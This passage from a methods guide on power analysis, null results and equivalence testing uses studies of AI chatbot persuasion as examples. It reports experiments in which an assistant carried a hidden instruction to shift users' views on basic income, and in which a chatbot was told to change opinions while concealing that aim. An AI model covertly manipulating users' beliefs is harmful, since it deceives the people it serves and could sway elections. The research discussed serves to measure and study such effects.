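Comparing a treatment's effect between subgroups also requires a large sample. The difference between the two effects is called an interaction. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2018) compares the sample this requires with the sample needed to estimate the overall effect, assuming the interaction is half as large. If half the sample are women, the estimate for each sex uses half the data, and subtracting one estimate from the other combines their errors. This doubles the standard error,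 so the sample must be four times as large to estimate the interaction as precisely as the overall effect. Because the interaction is also half as large, the sample must be four times larger again, or 16 times the original size.

In the petition example, this would mean an effect of 3.75 points on one sex and 2.25 on the other. Detecting the difference takes about 36,500 people per group, and the original trial would have had only a 10% chance of finding it. The factor of 16 depends on Gelman's assumption about the size of the difference. If the appeal raised signing by 4.5 points among women and 1.5 among men, the difference would equal the average effect, and a sample four times as large as the original would be enough.

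Researchers sometimes avoid this calculation by testing each subgroup separately and reporting that the message worked for one but not the other. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, calls this bad reasoning, because one estimate can be just above the threshold for significance and the other just below it. In the basic income study, the hidden instruction's effect was 0.060 SD among people who trusted the assistant and 0.021 SD among those who did not. The difference was far from significant (p = 0.38), even though one estimate was about three times the other. The p-value implies that the difference had a standard error of about 0.044 SD, so the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.12 SD or more, which is over three times the effect in the whole sample.

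A meta-analysis can have the same problem with even less data. Hölbling and colleagues found that the AI model, the format and the topic made no significant difference when tested one at a time. All three became significant when combined in one regression, and the older GPT-3 models appeared more persuasive than GPT-4. The regression estimated six coefficients from 12 results, and the researchers warn that it may have fitted noise, which seems the most likely explanation.

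A better design can sometimes reduce the number of participants needed. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a warning halves the effect of a chatbot that moves people by 0.36 SD. The researcher could give the warning to half of the people in a persuasive chat and half of those in a neutral chat, but each of the four groups would need about 970 people. A warning about chatbots is unlikely by itself to change anyone's view of, say, basic income. If the researcher is willing to assume that it has no such effect, everyone can have the persuasive chat. The study then needs only two groups of about 485, a quarter as many people in total.

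### Simulating complex designs

The formulas above suit a simple comparison of two groups. They don't account for participants who have several conversations or for human persuaders who each talk with many people. In the donation experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 18 canvassers spoke with 1,019 people, or about 57 each. If 1% of the variation in donations depended on which canvasser someone met, those 1,019 people would provide as much information as about 650 independent participants. In their attitude experiments, the researchers used a model that accounts for similarities between conversations with the same persuader or the same participant.

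For designs like this, simulating the study is usually easier than finding the right formula. MRC CBU's *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?* describes how to do this by generating random data many times, analysing each dataset and counting how often the result is significant.

For the petition trial, the researcher would write a short program that simulates 4,000 people, makes 60% of them readers and assigns half to each group. The program would then draw signatures at the expected rates, remove a realistic number of dropouts and run the planned analysis. If 800 of 1,000 simulated trials give a significant result, the power is about 80%, give or take 2.5 percentage points.

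The same program can show how much power the study loses if fewer people open the appeal, or if the effect is half as large as the researcher hopes. It can also reveal mistakes in the analysis. If the researcher sets the appeal's effect to zero and far more than 5% of the simulated trials still show a significant effect, the analysis plan is flawed. An exposed-only analysis of the petition example would fail this test almost every time. In his reply to Lakens, Gelman says he tells students and colleagues never to collect data before doing such a simulation.

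## What a null result shows

A null result is an estimate that is not statistically significant. The message may have no effect, but a message that works can also produce a null result. In the petition example, where the appeal raises signing by 3 percentage points, a trial with 500 people per group would miss the effect about three times in four.

| Explanation for a null | Evidence that points to it |
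|---|---|
| The message has little or no effect | The interval excludes every effect large enough to matter, and none of the problems below seems likely |
| Too few participants | The interval includes both zero and effects that matter |
| Too little exposure | Few people opened the message, or it told them nothing new |
| An inattentive or contaminated sample | Many people fail checks before assignment, and a treatment known to work has a weak effect too |
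| An insensitive outcome | Nearly everyone in the control group gives the same answer, or a treatment known to work doesn't change this outcome |

Researchers often conclude too quickly that a non-significant result means there was no effect. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) found "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and in almost all of them that conclusion was based on a non-significant result.

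### Reading the interval

Suppose one petition trial with 500 people per group estimates an effect of 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.4 to 5.4. Another, with 20,000 per group, estimates 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Both results are null. But if the appeal has to raise signing by 2 points to pay for itself, the larger trial shows that it isn't worth the money, while the smaller one is too imprecise to show whether it is.

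The field experiment on basic income is a real case between these two. Velez and colleagues counted support for paying adults $1,500 a month as a yes vote in an imaginary ballot, and any other answer as a no. Eight weeks of the hidden instruction moved this vote by 1 point, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7. The interval clearly excludes an effect close to the 21 points from one open conversation.

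The null result doesn't exclude effects that could decide a close vote. If every voter used the assistant and the company pushed them all the same way, a 3.7-point shift would turn a 47–53 defeat into a narrow win. If only a third of voters used it, the shift would be 1.2 points, which could still reverse a 49–51 result. Velez and colleagues say that effects as small as theirs could matter in a close election.

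Some researchers instead argue from statistical power that if a study had an 80% chance of detecting a 3.2-point effect and found no significant effect, the true effect is probably smaller than 3.2 points. *Making 'null effects' informative* (Harms and Lakens, 2018) describes this approach as superseded. One problem is that it ignores the estimated effect. If the original petition trial had estimated an effect of 2.1 points, the result would be non-significant, but the interval would run from −0.1 to 4.3, which includes 3.2.

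### Testing whether an effect is too small to matter

No experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero. With an equivalence test, a researcher can show that it lies inside a range declared too small to matter. Before collecting data, the researcher chooses the smallest effect of interest, Δ, which is 2 points in the petition example. One test then checks whether the data rule out effects of −Δ or below, and another checks whether they rule out effects of +Δ or above. For an estimate *e* with standard error *s*, both of these must hold:

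(*e* + Δ) / *s* > 1.645 and (*e* − Δ) / *s* < −1.645.

The two one-sided tests give the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval, *e* ± 1.645*s*, lies entirely inside the equivalence range. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% risk of error at one end of the range. The overall risk of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most 5%, since the true effect can't be beyond both ends at once.

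A researcher who runs both an ordinary significance test and an equivalence test can get four results. These invented petition trials use a range of ±2 points:

| People per group | Estimate | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.2 | −0.5 to 0.9 | −0.4 to 0.8 | Any effect is too small to matter |
| 20,000 | 1.1 | 0.4 to 1.8 | 0.5 to 1.7 | The appeal works, but too weakly to pay for itself |
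| 2,000 | 3.0 | 0.8 to 5.2 | 1.1 to 4.9 | The appeal works, but may not pay for itself |
| 2,000 | 1.0 | −1.2 to 3.2 | −0.9 to 2.9 | Undecided |

If the appeal has no effect, a trial needs about 5,150 people per group for an 80% chance of passing this test.

Choosing the range is the hard part. The campaign can base it on what a signature is worth. In a medical example from Harms and Lakens, patients start to say they feel slightly better after a 9 mm change on a 100 mm pain scale. Attitude scales rarely have such a threshold. When there is no better basis, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect the study has enough participants to detect.

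That fallback makes the range depend more on the researcher's budget than on the importance of the effect. With 100 people per group, the range would be about ±0.4 SD, so even the 0.36 SD effect of the open conversation about basic income would count as too small to matter.

A researcher who sets the range after seeing the data can always make it wide enough for the result to pass. Readers can guard against this by looking at the end of the 90% interval further from zero, which gives the narrowest symmetrical range the data support. For the imaginary ballot on basic income, the 90% interval runs from about −1.2 to 3.3 points, so the result would pass with a range of ±4 points but not ±2.

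### Checking exposure, the sample and the outcome

A null result can be precise for everyone offered a message but very imprecise for those who read it. Suppose 14% of each group sign in a trial with 2,000 people per group, but only 10% of the treatment group open the appeal. The estimated ITT effect is zero, with an interval of about 2.2 points either way. Dividing by the exposure rate widens the interval to about 22 points either way for readers. The campaign would learn that offering the appeal to this audience achieves little, but it would learn almost nothing about how persuasive the text is.

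Participants can also read a message without learning anything new. Kane (2024), in *More than meets the ITT*, gives the example of an experiment that warned people about the coronavirus at the height of the pandemic. A manipulation check can help identify this problem if the researcher uses it to compare the whole treatment group with the whole control group. If both groups are equally worried about the virus after the treatment group reads the warning, the experiment has not tested the effect of greater worry.

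Inattention and bots mostly shrink an effect without removing it. Kane cites estimates of inattention from about 15% to 40%, which would still leave more than half of the effect. A poor sample is therefore most likely to explain a null result in a study that had barely enough participants to detect the effect. A larger effect among people who passed an attention check before random assignment would support this explanation.

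An outcome can be insensitive because it has little room to change. If 97% of the control group already sign a petition, no appeal can raise signing by more than 3 percentage points. A coarse measure can also miss change. In the field experiment, the hidden instruction had a barely significant effect on the average of three questions about basic income, but no detectable effect on the imaginary ballot, which used only one of them. Moving from strong to mild opposition does not change a person's vote on that ballot.

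When the outcome is donations, a few large gifts can make averages very noisy. EGAP's *10 Things Your Null Result Might Mean*, a guide from a research network, notes that a test that ranks the amounts may then detect an effect that a comparison of averages misses. This test shows whether treated people tend to give more, but not how much more money the charity receives. Researchers should choose between the tests in advance, since trying both and reporting the better result makes false positives more likely.

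Finally, an average effect of zero can hide opposite effects on different people. An appeal might win over people on the left and put off people on the right by the same amount. On a rating scale, this would usually make answers more spread out in the treatment group than in the control group. The spread of a yes/no outcome depends only on its average, so it can't reveal opposite effects, and the researcher would need to compare the effects on groups chosen in advance.

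### Positive controls

A positive control is a treatment known to work, given to a random part of the same sample. In the petition trial, a third group could receive an appeal that increased signing rates in earlier trials. If that appeal fails too, the researcher should suspect the sample, the signing page or low exposure before concluding that the AI-written appeal is weak.

The open conversation served as the positive control in the field experiment. It moved the imaginary ballot by 21 points, so the participants were persuadable and the question could register a change. But this doesn't show that the study could detect a small effect. With a standard error of 1.36 points, it could reliably detect only effects of about 4 points or more on this question. A positive control is most informative when its effect is close to the smallest effect of interest, though detecting an effect that small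 takes many more participants.

A positive control also tests only the steps it shares with the main treatment. The open conversation took place inside the final survey, so it could not show whether a hidden instruction would work through the everyday assistant. The earlier test about social media used that assistant, but the researchers paid participants to discuss the subject.

### A label on a chatbot

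Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system. For *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether this makes a chatbot less persuasive. They had 1,500 UK adults on Prolific talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot was the same for everyone, but participants saw one of three things:

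- no disclosure;
- a card before the chat and a banner during it, both saying that the content was AI-generated;
- the same label, plus the chatbot's instructions, which told it to change the participant's opinion and hide that aim.

The label changed the chatbot's effect by 0.06 points on a 100-point scale, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08. The researchers had preregistered an equivalence range of ±3.7 points. With a standard error of 1.23, the two test statistics are about 3.1 and −3.0, so the result passes the equivalence test (p = 0.0016).

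The registered range was rather wide. The chatbot moved people 12.6 points without a label, so a label that removed a quarter of that effect would have counted as unimportant. But the data rule out a reduction of more than about 2 points, or roughly a sixth of the chatbot's effect.

The third group is a good positive control. The chatbot was 6.8 points less persuasive when its aim and instructions were revealed than when only the label was shown (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3). People therefore paid attention to disclosures shown this way, and the attitude questions could detect a change in persuasion.

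AI-written answers are also unlikely to explain the null result. A text classifier flagged 92 participants (6.1%) for using AI to write some or all of their text. Without them, the label's estimated effect was again 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −2.08 to 2.20. Excluding them could bias the estimate, because most of the flagged text came from the chat itself, and the classifier flagged participants far more often when they wrote more. But even if all 92 had ignored the label, a true effect of 3.7 points would have appeared as about 3.5.

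The most likely reason for the null result is that participants didn't need the label to know they were talking to an AI. When the researchers asked participants whom they had talked with, 98% of the group without a label said an AI chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore provide good evidence that labelling an obvious chatbot does little to reduce persuasion. Their experiment can't show how people would respond if they believed they were talking to a person and then learned it was an AI.

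### A label on a written message

A label can change people's beliefs about who wrote a message much more when they can't easily tell for themselves. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. About 95% of those who saw the AI label thought AI had written the message, compared with 31% of those who saw no label.

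Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale after people read the messages. This shows that answers on the scale could still rise, but it is weaker evidence than a randomised positive control would give, because everyone read a message and some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

| Comparison | Difference in persuasion (95% interval) | 90% interval, calculated from it |
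|---|---|---|
| AI label v. no label | 0.11 points (−1.73 to 1.96) | −1.4 to 1.7 |
| AI label v. human label | −1.04 points (−2.89 to 0.80) | −2.6 to 0.5 |

Gallegos and colleagues do not report an equivalence test, but they planned the sample to detect a difference of 3 points. Both comparisons would pass an equivalence test with a range of ±3 points. Only the first, between an AI label and no label, would pass with ±2, so the evidence that an AI label has little effect compared with no label is fairly strong. This is the comparison that matters for a labelling law. The second comparison does not rule out that people find a message noticeably less persuasive when they think it came from an AI instead of a human expert.

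One weakness of the study is that the attention check came at the end. The researchers recruited 1,725 people and dropped the roughly 7% who failed it (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025, preprint). The labels seem unlikely to have affected who failed, but an analysis that included everyone would show whether dropping these people changed the result.

#### Why dropping the unexposed cannot rescue a null

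Gallegos and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the people who disbelieved their label, 29 in the AI-label group and 57 in the human-label group. The difference between the groups grew from −1.04 to −1.82 points, and the p-value fell from 0.27 to 0.063. This might suggest that the full analysis missed a real effect because some people didn't believe the label.

Disbelief can explain only a small part of that growth. Compared with the human label, the AI label raised the share of people who believed an AI was the author by at least 84 percentage points. Dividing −1.04 by 0.84 gives −1.24, not −1.82, and leaves the p-value at about 0.27.

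The rest of the change from −1.04 to −1.82 could come from which participants remained after the exclusions. People who suspect that a supposedly human message came from an AI may be sceptical in general. If the 57 people dropped from the human-label group had moved about 7 points less than the others in that group, and the 29 dropped from the AI-label group were typical of theirs, that alone would explain the whole change.

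#### Labels that do have an effect

Labels can change other outcomes. Noels and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the researchers labelled them as AI-written. But how persuasive people think an argument is may not match how much it changes their minds.

Labels on images may also work differently from labels on written arguments. In two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' central claims by 0.21 and 0.25 SD. This may be because a picture serves as evidence that something happened and the label undermines that evidence, whereas readers can still judge an argument on its merits whoever wrote it.

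### Whether attitude and behaviour effects are unrelated

A correlation can also be a null result. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues compared how much each version of the chatbot changed attitudes with how much it increased signing. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of AI model and prompt in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. They conclude that the effects on attitudes and signing are uncorrelated.

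There are too few conditions to support that conclusion, and both 95% intervals include fairly strong positive and negative correlations. If the true correlation were zero, researchers would need about 90 conditions for an 80% chance of showing that it lies between −0.3 and 0.3.

Noise in the estimates generally pulls the observed correlation towards zero as well. In the first experiment, each condition had about 430 people, so chance alone could give its signing rate a standard error of up to 2.4 points. If the true effects on signing had an SD of 2 points, only about 41% of the variation between conditions would be real. A true correlation of 0.8 would then appear as about 0.5, even with perfectly measured attitude effects. (Because the same people supplied both outcomes, chance differences between conditions could also push the correlation up.)

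Noise was a smaller problem in the second experiment. The reported test for differences between strategies suggests that about 69% of the variation in their effects on signing was real. With that much noise, a perfect correlation could still appear as high as 0.83. The experiment's main limitation is that it compared only eight strategies.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues have better evidence that changing minds and prompting action work differently. In the first experiment, the chatbot versions from which people said they learned most also changed attitudes most (*r* = 0.87, interval roughly 0.64 to 0.96), but reported learning did not predict the effect on signing (*r* = −0.15, interval roughly −0.61 to 0.39). The two intervals don't overlap. The first correlation is something like a positive control, because it shows that 15 conditions were enough to detect a very strong relationship.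 It does not prove that learning changed attitudes, since people may also report learning more because a chatbot changed their minds.

The most convincing evidence comes from comparing prompts, because the researchers assigned them at random. In the first experiment, telling the model to give information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for other prompts, while the effects on signing were similar. In the second, the information strategy changed attitudes the most but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points compared with about 20 for the other strategies. Even before adjusting for baseline answers, this difference in signing is more than twice its standard error.

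In an exploratory analysis, the researchers also found that attitudes changed mainly among people who had not already supported the petition, the opposite of the pattern for signing. Supporters had less room to move up the attitude scale, but a robustness check suggested that this didn't explain the difference.

Together, these results make it risky to choose a strategy for winning signatures based on its effect on attitudes. They don't show that effects on attitudes and signatures are unrelated in general. The information strategy still won many more signatures than a neutral chat.

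### Bayes factors

While an equivalence test is used to decide whether an effect is too small to matter, a Bayes factor measures how strongly the data favour one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the data if there is no effect, divided by their probability under a stated alternative. The alternative has to specify how likely each effect size is.

In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, the label's estimated effect was 0.06 points, with a standard error of 1.23. Suppose the alternative is that the true effect comes from a bell curve centred on zero. The Bayes factor in favour of no effect then depends heavily on the width of that curve:

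| SD of plausible effects | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.3 |
| 3.7 points | 3.2 |
| 10 points | 8.2 |

The data are evidence against large effects but barely distinguish zero from very small ones. Someone who initially considered no effect and the middle alternative equally likely should now put the probability of no effect at about 76% (3.2 / 4.2). Reporting only the largest of the three figures would make the evidence look stronger than it is, so the report should justify the choice of alternative.

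### Reporting a null

A useful report presents its main finding as an estimate with an interval, in units readers can interpret. In the petition trial, the researcher might write: "Offering the appeal changed the signing rate by 0.2 percentage points (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Before the trial, we decided that an effect below 2 points would not cover the cost." Readers who care about smaller effects can then judge the result for themselves. If the interval includes effects that matter, the researcher should call the result inconclusive.

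Readers also need to know how many people the researcher assigned, lost and excluded in each group, and how many opened the message. The control group's answers show whether the outcome had room to change. Researchers should report an estimate and interval for a positive control, because readers can't tell how small an effect the study could detect if they know only that the control worked.

Researchers should publish precise null results and make the data available for inconclusive ones. EGAP recommends sharing the working paper and data publicly if no journal will take the study. Combining several inconclusive trials may produce a clear result, but only if the trials that detected no effect are available too.
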